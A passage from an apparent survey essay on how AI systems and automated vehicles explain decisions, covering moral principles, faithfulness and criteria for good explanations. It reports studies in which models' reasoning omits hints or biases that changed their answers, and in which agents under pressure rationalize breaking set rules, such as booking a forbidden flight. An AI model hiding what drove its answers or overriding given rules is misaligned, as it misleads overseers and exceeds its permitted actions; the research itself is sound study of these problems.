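- **Utilitarianism** permits a plan if no other reachable outcome has a higher total value.
- **Do-no-harm** permits a plan if it does not cause any of the bad facts in the outcome.

The paper uses the trolley problem as an example. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. In this example, the deaths of the five people count as −5 and their survival as 5, while the death of the one person counts as −1 and that person's survival as 1. Neither pulling the lever nor refraining is treated as bad in itself.

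| Principle | Refrain | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permitted | Permitted |
| Utilitarianism | Forbidden (total −4) | Permitted (total 4) |
| Do-no-harm | Permitted | Forbidden |

When a principle forbids a plan, the program finds sufficient and necessary explanations of the verdict. For example, if a plan contains two bad actions, the necessary explanation names both.

The program can also compare the robot's plan with an alternative:

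1. The user asks why the robot plans to do A rather than B, and chooses a principle.
2. The program searches for a plan that includes B and satisfies the principle.
3. If there isn't one, it drops the principle and finds a plan that includes B anyway, so that it can show what is wrong with it.
4. It reports whether each plan is permissible, and why.

Suppose the robot applies the do-no-harm principle and recommends refraining, and a user asks why it does not recommend pulling the lever. The generated explanation is that the man could refrain, which is permissible because his action would not cause the five deaths, or pull the lever, which is impermissible because his action would cause the death of the one.

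The user can then ask the same question under utilitarianism. The explanation is now that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, and pulling the lever is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. It omits that utilitarianism forbids refraining. In the paper's example, the user is persuaded and pulls the lever. This is a little worrying because someone who can keep changing the principle may eventually find one that permits what they already wanted to do.

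The numbers assigned to outcomes can also be wrong. The paper begins with a film in which Frank, a retired jewel thief, gets his care robot to help him plan a heist to impress a woman called Jennifer. The heist counts as permissible under Frank's principle because impressing Jennifer has the highest value. An explanation could report this accurately without justifying the heist.

To test the explanations, the researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 245, leaving out those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Participants read the trolley problem and a robot's judgment of it. The judgment relied on one of the three principles and covered either pulling the lever alone or both pulling it and refraining. Participants then predicted how the robot would judge a different case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a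 bridge to his death.

People who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had read either of the other explanations. The best evidence that participants used the reasons, and not just the verdict, comes from the shorter explanations. The deontological and utilitarian versions both said that pulling the lever was permissible and differed only in the reason, yet they led to different predictions. Whether an explanation covered both options made no significant difference.

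This is good evidence that a sentence or two can reveal which principle a robot follows, at least for simple principles and a well-known dilemma. The study did not test whether participants became better at judging whether the robot was right. To judge that, they would also need to know which principles and values the robot *should* follow.

### Reasons in everyday driving

Drivers often have to decide whether to wait, overtake or bend a rule, but they rarely face trolley problems. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about the normative reasons that should guide automated vehicles in these everyday decisions. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Their expertise included motion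 planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology.

The researchers sorted the experts' answers into 13 categories of reasons:

- **Law and society:** regulatory compliance, social legitimacy, fairness and equality, adaptation to local culture and norms, and environmental responsibility.
- **The journey:** safety, efficiency, comfort, acceptance by users and the public, and managing interactions with other people on the road.
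- **Control of the vehicle:** continuous control, warning drivers before handing control back to them, and allowing for drivers' limited attention.

The experts then watched a video of an automated vehicle behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger had an important meeting. The opposite lane was empty, but double yellow lines prohibited crossing into it, and no safe place to pass was visible.

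Only one expert, the specialist in law, said the vehicle *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, even if this meant crossing the lines. Some argued that following closely would make the cyclist uncomfortable, and others that holding up traffic would frustrate people and increase emissions. Experts used safety to support both choices. One expected the vehicle to stay back to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought disrupting traffic was itself a risk.

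Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts put safety first, ahead of efficiency, comfort and public acceptance, and thought other considerations could override obeying the law. The researchers recommend that vehicles always prioritise safety and obey the law by default, with limited exceptions when a rule conflicts with more important values and breaking it is safe.

This ranking is tentative because the researchers inferred it from the way the experts talked. They did ask the experts to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and policymakers, but left those answers for a later paper. The present results come from questions that were mainly about what would happen, so the opinions about what *should* happen came from experts who volunteered them. Experts who favoured overtaking often gave several reasons and treated them as equally important. One expert also pointed out that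 a vehicle required to avoid all risk might never move.

The justification also depends mostly on whether breaking the rule is safe. Double yellow lines usually mark places where overtaking is dangerous, and an empty lane may be occupied five seconds later. An explanation such as "the car crossed the line because the lane was empty" would therefore not show that crossing was safe. A more useful explanation would include how far ahead the car could detect traffic and how long it needed to pass.

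Eighteen experts can't settle what makes a manoeuvre right, but their answers can help people who write or judge explanations anticipate the considerations a critic is likely to raise. The answers also suggest that citing the law will not satisfy everybody.

### Judging systems by their results

The proposals so far assume that someone can find out enough about a decision to assess the reasons for it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that this is possible for many automated systems and recommends judging them by their outcomes.

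Taylor begins with the purpose of explanations, which is to make decisions transparent. Transparency helps people check whether they were treated fairly, pursue their own goals and find out whether a system harms society. To help in these ways, an explanation must identify factors that made a difference to the decision, at a level of detail that suits the person asking.

That level can be demanding. Suppose a bank rejects a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. An applicant who simply wants to succeed next time may not need to know more. But someone assessing fairness would want to know *why* loan history matters. It might show that a person handles credit responsibly, or it might simply be a sign of wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. What this person wants is the reason for using the factor, and Taylor sees three obstacles to a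 right to such explanations:

1. In complex systems, it may be impossible to identify the factors that made the difference.
2. Automated systems may not have reasons at all. Asking one for its reasons may be as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you.
3. Companies would have to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. A right to explanation exists only if the benefits are great enough to justify this burden.

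Taylor considers the reply that a company could have reasons even if its system does not, but notes that companies often keep their reasons secret too. Outcomes are easier to examine. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes sentencing more racist, that is enough to condemn it, whatever goes on inside it. This fits the familiar political idea that an institution can be unjust without anybody intending it.

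These obstacles vary a lot between systems. The car in the driving example follows explicit rules, so its engineers can easily identify what made the difference. The car has no reasons of its own for keeping away from cyclists, but the person who wrote the rule presumably had some, and the manufacturer could publish them. The third obstacle is partly a matter of degree, since American lenders already have to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

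Outcomes are also a poor guide to single decisions. If the car brakes hard for nothing and nobody is hurt, that may be only because no one happened to be close behind. A careful decision can also end badly. Outcomes become informative over thousands of journeys, when regulators can see whether one model brakes for nothing far more often than another. They could use that comparison to decide whether to allow the car on the road, but it would not help a passenger judge whether this particular braking was reasonable. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and people's ability to pursue their goals.

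### Reasons as well as good results

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that even people who would judge AI systems by their results have reason to want explanations, because results may suffer without them. In an experiment that Buijsman cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They did slightly worse with its advice (53.9% correct) than a control group did without it (55.5%), largely because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Better explanations might have helped them decide when to trust the system. Explanations could also help organisations correct mistakes, because a person who accepts all the facts behind a decision can't say what is wrong with the reasoning until they know what it was.

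This reply depends partly on explanations that don't exist yet. Buijsman reports that common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments, although a few explanations designed for a particular task have helped. The argument is no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results once all these problems are taken into account.

The other reply is stronger and doesn't depend on results. Some legal philosophers hold that defendants must have a chance to be heard even when the court would reach the right verdict without them. A court that convicted only guilty people, but refused to hear them or tell them why, would still wrong them. Buijsman collects several arguments that extend this idea to automated decisions. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, which includes working out how to achieve their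 goals under a system of rules and holding somebody to account for mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others must be able to show that they do so legitimately. Babic and colleagues argue that giving a justification commits the powerful to something others can challenge, and shows respect for a person whose request they refuse.

Taylor could answer that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but the institution chose the system. If a bank can't give reasons for a neural network's decisions, it can use a simpler model, or have its staff make the decisions with the network in a supporting role. Buijsman favours the second option, in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. This approach would rule out having an employee merely check a network's recommendation to reject an applicant, but it would allow many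 other uses.

Explanations of a system as a whole can meet part of the obligation. A company could publish its system's goals, its error rates and how people can challenge its decisions. That would help people object to the system, but Buijsman points out that it would not help someone who accepts the system and thinks it made a mistake in their case.

This solution suits banks better than cars, because no employee has time to decide whether a car should brake. If a neural network made that decision and nobody could explain why, the manufacturer could still publish how often its cars brake unnecessarily and how often they hit cyclists. Passengers could use those figures to decide whether to ride in the car again. But a passenger hurt by a sudden stop would still have no way to tell whether that stop was a mistake.

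## Whether an explanation must be true to the process behind the action

The safety answer in the driving example gives a good reason for braking hard, but it misstates how the car came to brake, because the car's program never compares the risks. A passenger who believed it would expect the car to compare the risks next time too. Philosophers and engineers disagree about how faithful an explanation has to be, meaning how closely the stated reasons must match what produced the action.

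### Approximate truth and actual operation

Besold and Uckelman argue that an explanation need only approximate the truth, though it must also be relevant and useful to the asker. They draw on the history of science. Physicists replaced Thomson's model of the atom with Rutherford's, then with Bohr's, and later with wave mechanics, and each model is supposed to have had more explanatory power than the one before. That comparison would make no sense if the earlier models had explained nothing because they were false.

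The standard excludes some useful stories. Someone who believes that Thor makes thunder by banging a hammer on an anvil has an answer and can act on it, for example by offering a sacrifice. Besold and Uckelman call this a poor explanation because it is so far from the truth. They also deny that people's after-the-fact rationalizations of their own decisions are generally adequate explanations. They don't specify how close to the truth an explanation must be.

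Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, are stricter about social robots, which work among people. They hold that a robot's explanation must accurately represent its operation and objectives. One reason is that people need to know what kind of failure has occurred. A robot that drops a cup may have lost its grip or wrongly registered an instruction to let go, and these call for different repairs. Another is that an explanation implies something about what the robot will do next. Arnold and colleagues are especially critical of robots that cite norms their programs do not contain. They consider it "crass and manipulative" for a robot to say it was just trying to help if nothing in its program represents helping people.

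The two positions are closer than they look. Arnold and colleagues accept that no explanation can include every cause, and they describe their own robot's answers as accurate but imprecise. Besold and Uckelman reject rationalizations. Both groups would presumably accept "the car braked because there was something ahead and a cyclist beside it", even though it omits how many detectors reported the obstacle. The safety answer differs because it describes a comparison of risks that never took place.

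The argument from atomic models also works better for some machines than for others. Physicists used Bohr's model when they had nothing better. The manufacturer of the car in the driving example has the rules and can record which ones applied, so it has no such excuse for an inaccurate account. For a large neural network, an approximation may be the best anyone can offer.

### An honest account of a wrong decision

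The incentive to give a false explanation is strongest when the true one is embarrassing. *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them* (Baum, Köhl and Schmidt, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank whose hiring system ranks a young Black woman last because it is biased against people of colour. The system could cite her lack of work experience, which had no influence on the ranking but would make it look permissible, or it could accurately report that it treated people of colour as less qualified.

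Baum and colleagues argue that the accurate explanation damages the system's trustworthiness less. If a system reliably reports its real reasons, people have no grounds to suspect that it is hiding other bad decisions. The accurate explanation may also help the applicant limit the harm, and engineers can use it to see what to fix.

This argument is about how much trust the system deserves. An applicant who believed the false explanation would probably trust the system more than one who learned the truth, so a bank might prefer to give the false one. Accuracy doesn't make the biased system trustworthy either, since Baum and colleagues also require it to act for permissible reasons. The better argument for accuracy is that people can't correct a wrong they don't know about. An applicant who believed that work experience was the problem might work for two years to gain more and be ranked last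 again.

Accuracy can conflict with being understandable. A record of every signal in a neural network would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Baum and colleagues propose a mechanism with three parts:

1. A Confabulator looks at the system's inputs and outputs and invents explanations that people can understand.
2. An Extractor obtains an accurate record of what happened inside the system, which people probably can't understand.
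3. A Matchmaker selects an invented explanation that accounts for the same outputs as the accurate one, and that makes the decision look permissible only if it really was.

The Confabulator is not enough by itself because different processes can produce the same output. If a program turns the list 5, 3, 0 into 0, 3, 5, it may be sorting the numbers or reversing them. The other two parts are much harder to build, and Baum and colleagues only sketch them. They also ask how anyone could be certain that the parts were trustworthy.

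### When the reasons are generated text

A language model learns what explanations sound like from a vast amount of human writing, but this does not guarantee that its own explanations match the computation behind its answers. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that people can explain wrong answers and leave their biases out of their explanations, so models may learn to do the same. Explanations can also contain material that was never meant to describe the process. Someone might explain why 12 divided by 4 is 3 by imagining a pizza with 12 slices, even if they did the division another way. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's study of GPT-4, 86 of the 137 explanations contained illustrative elements of this general kind.

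Many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, but so can things the text doesn't mention. Nobody has a readable record of the model's real reasons to compare with the chain of thought, so researchers change something in the question and check whether the stated reasons reflect the change.

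*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. Twelve openly available models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. The reasoning acknowledged the answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and the model's supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

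These figures depend heavily on the method. A second classifier, which looked for key phrases before consulting other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. An earlier study by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), whose method Young adapted, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but this is not good evidence that models became more faithful, because Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

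Users often see only the final answer, which may be less informative than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it.

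### Reasons that never come up

Hints are artificial, but similar omissions occur in decisions like the bank's. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic, such as the gender suggested by the applicant's name, and compared the decisions. They counted a characteristic as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

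Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. In its reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in the first case but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

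The unstated effects in hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. Across the three tasks, all the unstated gender effects favoured women and all the unstated race effects favoured minority applicants, the opposite of the bias that Baum and colleagues imagined. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that some of the edits may have changed more than the intended characteristic. But when they tested their method on biases they had planted, it detected 85% of those that a model was told to hide and never flagged one that was openly stated.

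A stated reason may have mattered even if the explanation left out another influence. The debt ratio may have counted in both loan decisions, with religion making the difference between them. But a rejected applicant whose explanation mentioned only debt would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

### Explanations that predict without being true

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make decisions and explain them. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas in driving. Five other models then predicted each model's decision in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the first.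 The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The models' actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

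Driving dilemmas had the lowest average score, at 6%. In one, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

A helpful explanation may still be false about the process, as in Zerilli's example of a model that seems to use race but uses facts that correlate with it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacement models had no information about how the first model had reached its decision, yet their explanations produced predictive gains of 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations did better by only 2 to 4 points. This small but consistent advantage is some evidence that models can report information about themselves that an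 outsider lacks. But most of the predictive value came from a plausible account of the answer, which any capable model could supply.

In driving, researchers can also remove the reasoning and see whether the car behaves differently. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that this made little difference to the quality of driving plans, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. The paper concludes that the reasoning is probably a by-product of training. Manalu and colleagues also found a weak connection between reasoning and driving. They deleted an object that the reasoning had picked out from the scene to see whether the reasoning and path would change. They caution that no single test of this kind fully settles whether the reasoning is faithful.

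Engineers can train a driving model so that its written reasoning agrees with its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a program called Pinocchio that detects inconsistencies between what a driving model observes, what it writes and what it does. Using it to reward the model during training made the reasoning more consistent. Passengers would benefit, because a car that gave "slowing for a cyclist" as its reason would at least slow down. But agreement does not prove that the stated reason produced the action, since both could result from something the text leaves out. *Commit2Drive* (2026) adds that training of this kind only encourages consistency, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model's planner.

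### Agents that argue their way past a rule

Agents may also start giving different kinds of reasons when their rules make a goal harder to achieve. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave five language models 1,000 tasks with strict rules. The tasks came from three existing tests, which covered travel planning, web browsing and software tool use, and from a new set of medical scenarios. Under high pressure, breaking a rule was the easiest way to achieve the goal, and sometimes the only way.

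The researchers measured the share of applicable rules an agent followed and the share of tasks it succeeded at. Success included achieving the goal by breaking a rule and refusing an impossible task with an explanation. GPT-4o also rated each agent's reasoning on a scale from 0 (citing the rule and refusing) to 5 (arguing that the goal justified breaking the rule). A score of 2 meant the agent had broken a rule because it was confused or forgot.

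| Model | Rules followed: low pressure | Rules followed: high pressure | Success: low pressure | Success: high pressure | Rationalization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 4.6 |

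In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. Under low pressure, it noted that the policy strictly forbade flying and apologized that no permitted route existed. When the request emphasized urgency, the agent reasoned that following the strict policy would lead to failure and decided to book a flight as an exception.

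Jiang and Tang conclude that pressure moves agents from reasoning with rules to rationalizing violations, and that better reasoning makes the problem worse. The first conclusion rests mainly on individual cases like this one, because the paper gives one rationalization score per model and does not compare scores under low and high pressure. The second is doubtful because the two strongest models still followed more rules under high pressure than the others, even though their rule-following fell by the most percentage points. GPT-4o also rated its own reasoning along with the other models', although its ratings matched the majority view of three human raters in 92.3% of a sample of 300.

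The evidence that pressure makes agents break rules is stronger. When the researchers hid the urgency and the tool failures from the agent's planner, Gemini's drop in rule-following shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 points. When they asked GPT-4o to check its own plans for violations, its drop grew slightly, from 16.6 to 18 points, and its rationalization score rose to 4.8.

A rationalization in this sense can still be faithful. The Tokyo agent's stated reason for booking the flight, that the traveller had to arrive on time, may well have produced the decision. If so, the agent accurately explained an impermissible act, like the honest version of the biased hiring system. Jiang and Tang suspect that explanations become less faithful under pressure, but their score measures how an agent argues and can't show whether the argument caused the action.

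### Reading the reasons off the program

Other systems draw their explanations from the same rules that select their actions. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated robot in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has two rules: to leave with as many objects as possible, and never to leave with anything it has not bought. The second rule has strict priority, so no number of extra objects could outweigh a theft. The robot can afford only one object, and it buys the glasses.

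Its planner looks for the course of action that violates the rules least. When someone asks why the robot did not do something else, the program answers in one of three ways:

1. If the robot did do it, the program points this out.
2. If it was impossible, the program reports that.
3. Otherwise, the program finds the least bad plan that includes it, and compares the violations with those in the actual plan.

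If a user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but that doing so would have broken more important rules. If the user asks for details, it adds that it would have left with glasses it had not bought. The user can also ask what the robot would do under different rules, and then make the change permanent.

These answers are faithful because the explanations and the plans depend on the same rules and priorities. The match is not quite perfect, because the program works out the alternative plan after the user asks, and the planner may never have considered it. But the planner would have rejected it for the reason the robot gives. The robot's behaviour also can't change unless someone changes its rules, whereas the Tokyo agent could reason its way to an exception.

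The design works only if users phrase their questions in specific ways and the robot has perfect knowledge of a world in which every action has a predictable result. A car on a real road lacks such knowledge, so it can follow its rules exactly and still be wrong about what is around it.

### A cyclist who isn't there

Suppose that in the driving example there is a real obstacle ahead, but the next lane is empty. A reflection causes a sensor to register a cyclist there, so the rule about cyclists bars the lane change and the car brakes hard. The explanation "A cyclist was alongside" is false, but "The car registered a cyclist alongside" is true and faithful to the process, because that detection barred the lane change.

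The opposite can happen too. The sensor might miss a cyclist who is there, and the car might stay in its lane only because a software fault prevents all lane changes.

| What happened | "A cyclist was alongside" | "The car registered a cyclist alongside" |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor correctly reported a cyclist | True | True |
| The sensor reported a cyclist in an empty lane | False | True |
| The sensor missed a real cyclist, and a fault barred the lane change | True | False |

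Philosophers disagree about how to describe a person's reason for acting when the person acts on a false belief. In *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, Alvarez distinguishes the dominant view, that a motivating reason is the agent's *believing* something, from the view that it is *what* the agent believes. Alvarez defends the second view, although false beliefs are a well-known difficulty for it. An engineer can avoid the dispute by having the car report what it registered without saying whether that was correct.

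Whichever view is correct, a false belief can explain an action without justifying it, as Othello's belief in Desdemona's infidelity did. If justification depends on the facts, a car's explanation that it stayed in its lane because of a cyclist justifies the action only if the cyclist was there. Since there was no cyclist, the car should have changed lane.

If justification depends instead on what it was reasonable to believe, the car's report is only a starting point, and an investigator would also have to ask whether the sensor was good enough to rely on. A faithful explanation leads the investigator to that question, while "a cyclist was alongside" would lead them to the rule about cyclists, which worked as intended.

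In the third case, the cyclist was a good reason to stay in the lane, but the car stayed because of a fault, so it did the right thing by luck. The explanation "A cyclist was alongside" would help to justify what the car did, but would conceal the fault, which will also stop the car changing lanes when the next lane is empty.

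## How philosophers and engineers combine or separate the criteria

No answer to the passenger does best on all five criteria. The table shows how the four candidate answers in the driving example score, assuming that the obstacle and the cyclist are both real.

| Answer | Selectiveness | Responsibility | Constrictiveness | Justifying reasons | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low | 1/2 | 0 of 2 alternatives | None stated | Accurate but partial |
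| Cyclist | High for "why not change lane?", low for "why not carry on?" | 1 | 1 of 2 | None stated | Accurate but partial |
| Full | Medium | 1 for each of its two facts | 2 of 2 | None stated | Accurate |
| Safety | Low | 0 | 2 of 2, if the car must do the safest thing | Yes, if it is true | Inaccurate |

How selective an explanation should be depends on the passenger's foil, the alternative they have in mind. A passenger with one foil in mind needs only half of the full answer, while one who wants to know how the car ended up braking needs all of it. The camera answer is short but of little use, because one report alone would not have made the car brake. The safety answer doesn't give a cause.

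The responsibility scores are for the outcome "braked hard". The camera's report had a backup, but the two facts in the full answer had none. The claim that braking is safest scores 0 because the program never compared the risks, so the claim played no part in the decision.

The safety answer would rule out both alternatives as less safe only if the car had to always do the safest thing, and this car has no such rule. The safety answer is also the only one that states a normative reason. The cyclist's presence counts against changing lane, but a passenger given the cyclist answer must still work out whether braking hard was the right response.

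### How the criteria constrain each other

Adding facts to an explanation can't make it less constrictive, as long as the rules have no exceptions. Let E be the facts an explanation states and X(E) the alternatives they exclude. If E′ contains every fact in E, then X(E′) contains every alternative in X(E).

However, the extra facts may not rule out any more options. Mentioning the cyclist rules out changing lane. Adding the camera's report rules out nothing more, because the rule requires two reports. Adding the radar's report as well rules out carrying on, but then adding the lidar's report rules out nothing further. Each addition makes the explanation longer, and so less selective for a passenger who didn't need it.

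Exceptions make this conflict worse. Suppose the car may change lane beside a cyclist who has stopped. The explanation "a cyclist was alongside" then doesn't exclude a lane change, because the cyclist might have stopped. The explanation would also have to say that the cyclist was moving, and a rule with ten exceptions might require ten such additions.

The cause with the highest degree of responsibility does not always exclude every alternative. The cyclist scores 1 but excludes only one of the two alternatives. A cause can also have a lower degree of responsibility without being less constrictive. If two cyclists had been alongside, each would score only 1/2, because the other would have prevented the lane change anyway, but mentioning either one would still exclude changing lane.

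None of these three criteria shows that the action was right. Suppose the manufacturer replaced the rule about cyclists with one that bars changing lanes beside a rival company's car, and such a car was alongside. The explanation "A rival's car was alongside" would be as selective as the cyclist answer, score 1 for responsibility and exclude one alternative. No formula based only on these three scores could distinguish the good reason from the bad one.

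Adding faithfulness to the formula would not help, since the car could accurately report the rule about rivals. But the other scores are of little use without faithfulness. A responsibility score calculated from a mistaken model of the program does not describe the actual program, and a false explanation such as "the steering jammed" can rule out alternatives just as well as a true one.

### Choosing one answer

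The case for combining the criteria is practical. When a passenger asks a question, the car has to give some answer, so its designers need a way to choose one. If they don't decide openly how to trade the criteria off against each other, they will still build some trade-off into the car.

The simplest method is to give each answer a number from 0 to 1 on every criterion and add them up. These are invented scores for a passenger who wonders why the car didn't change lane:

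| Answer | Selectiveness | Responsibility | Constrictiveness | Justifying reasons | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Full | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Camera | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The cyclist and full answers tie if selectiveness and constrictiveness have equal weight. If selectiveness has even slightly more weight, the cyclist answer wins, and if it has less, the full answer wins. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports evidence that explanations citing a single factor are too short, which is a reason not to give brevity too much weight, but it doesn't give a specific weight.

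A worse problem with the totals is that the safety answer scores higher than the camera answer even though it misdescribes how the car decided, because its good points make up for that. Setting minimum standards before comparing anything else avoids this. Two of the four requirements Besold and Uckelman propose are minimum standards, since an explanation must be accurate enough and truthful enough. The other two are that it communicates efficiently with its particular users and satisfies their desire to know. A minimum standard for faithfulness would eliminate the safety answer, but it would not settle the choice between the cyclist answer and the full answer, and somebody would still have to decide how much truth is enough.

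Engineers can also use a checklist. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) checks a method of explaining legal decisions against the four features of good explanations that Miller identified. It finds that the explanations have all four and are especially strong on selectivity, whereas some earlier systems presented every available argument and objection. Such a checklist is easy to apply, but Miller's four features do not cover whether an explanation is faithful or shows that the decision was right.

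Another approach is to search for an explanation that meets one criterion and use a second to guide the search. Yaacov and colleagues, for example, used responsibility scores to find necessary explanations faster. The search method has to suit the rules. A search that kept adding whichever single fact excluded the most alternatives would pick the cyclist and then stop, because no single detector's report excludes any more. It would find the full explanation only if it also tried pairs of reports.

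### One interface and several explainers

Winikoff proposes an architecture for systems with several components in which each component has its own explainer, a program that uses methods suited to that component. Each component also keeps a "black box", a record of details such as the information it held when it applied a rule. The user uses a single interface, which passes questions to the explainers and filters their answers using a model of what the user already knows.

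Users can ask why the system did or believed something, what something is, how it works, or what would happen if the situation were different. In a "what if" question, the user supplies the difference and asks for the outcome, whereas in a contrastive question the user supplies the outcomes and asks for the difference.

Winikoff suggests three ways for the interface to find the right explainer:

1. It can send the question to all of them and let those that can't answer decline.
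2. If each component has its own set of actions, it can look up which component performs the action in question.
3. The system can label every action with the component that chose it.

An explainer can work from the black box alone, which keeps it separate from the system but may require a lot of storage. It can also query a component of the system, for example by showing variants of a picture to the image-processing software to see why it did not recognise a pedestrian. This shows what the component does now, which may differ from what it did at the time if somebody has updated it since.

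Answers come in parts, with links to other components, so a user can ask about any part. If the passenger in the driving example asks why the car didn't change lane, the question goes to the explainer for the rules, whose answer mentions the cyclist. If the passenger then asks why the car identified something as a cyclist, the interface follows the link to the explainer for the sensors, which might highlight part of a camera image.

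This eases the conflict between selectiveness and constrictiveness, because the car can start with a short answer and give the rest on request. Liao and colleagues likewise suggest that their care robot could explain itself through a dialogue of arguments. But giving details on request helps only passengers who know there is more to ask about, so a passenger satisfied with the answer about the cyclist will never hear about the detectors.

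Winikoff's paper describes a design rather than a working system, and it lists many unsolved problems. When several components contribute to a decision, the interface may receive two useful answers or none. The black boxes must be tamper-proof for anyone to rely on them. Users may also need to specify how complete an answer should be, and whether they are trying to learn or to assign blame. This again raises the problem of how to weight the criteria, but here the user would set the weights.

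### What different people need to understand

The case for separating the criteria starts with the people who ask. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that making a system intelligible has no value in itself and matters only when it helps people achieve their goals. They divide people into three groups, using a face recognition system as their example:

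| Group | What they need to know | Face recognition example |
|---|---|---|
| Affectees, whom the system affects but who don't use it | Which inputs made a difference | Whether their appearance, the surroundings or the sensor led to the match |
| Users | What the system does and when it works | What a match means, and in which conditions it is reliable |
| Engineers | How it works inside | The learning algorithm, the training data and later adjustments |

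The groups depend on goals rather than jobs, so a person can move between them. In the driving example, the cyclist is an affectee. A passenger deciding whether to ride in the car again is a user and needs something like the full answer to predict when the car will brake.

For affectees, Zhou and Danks do not require the explanation to match the system's process. Their example is a system that calculates x² − y², either by squaring both numbers and subtracting or by multiplying x + y by x − y. Someone who can change only x and y does not need to know which method it uses. Zhou and Danks also argue that a false belief can make a system more intelligible if the belief is simpler than the truth and wrong only about conditions the person will never meet. They still recommend true information as the default.

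This is convincing for people who want a different result next time, but less so for those who want to know whether the system wronged them, such as a prisoner who suspects that a risk score used race. Zhou and Danks mention that people may be owed a justification for decisions that affect them, but knowing which inputs made a difference doesn't justify the decision.

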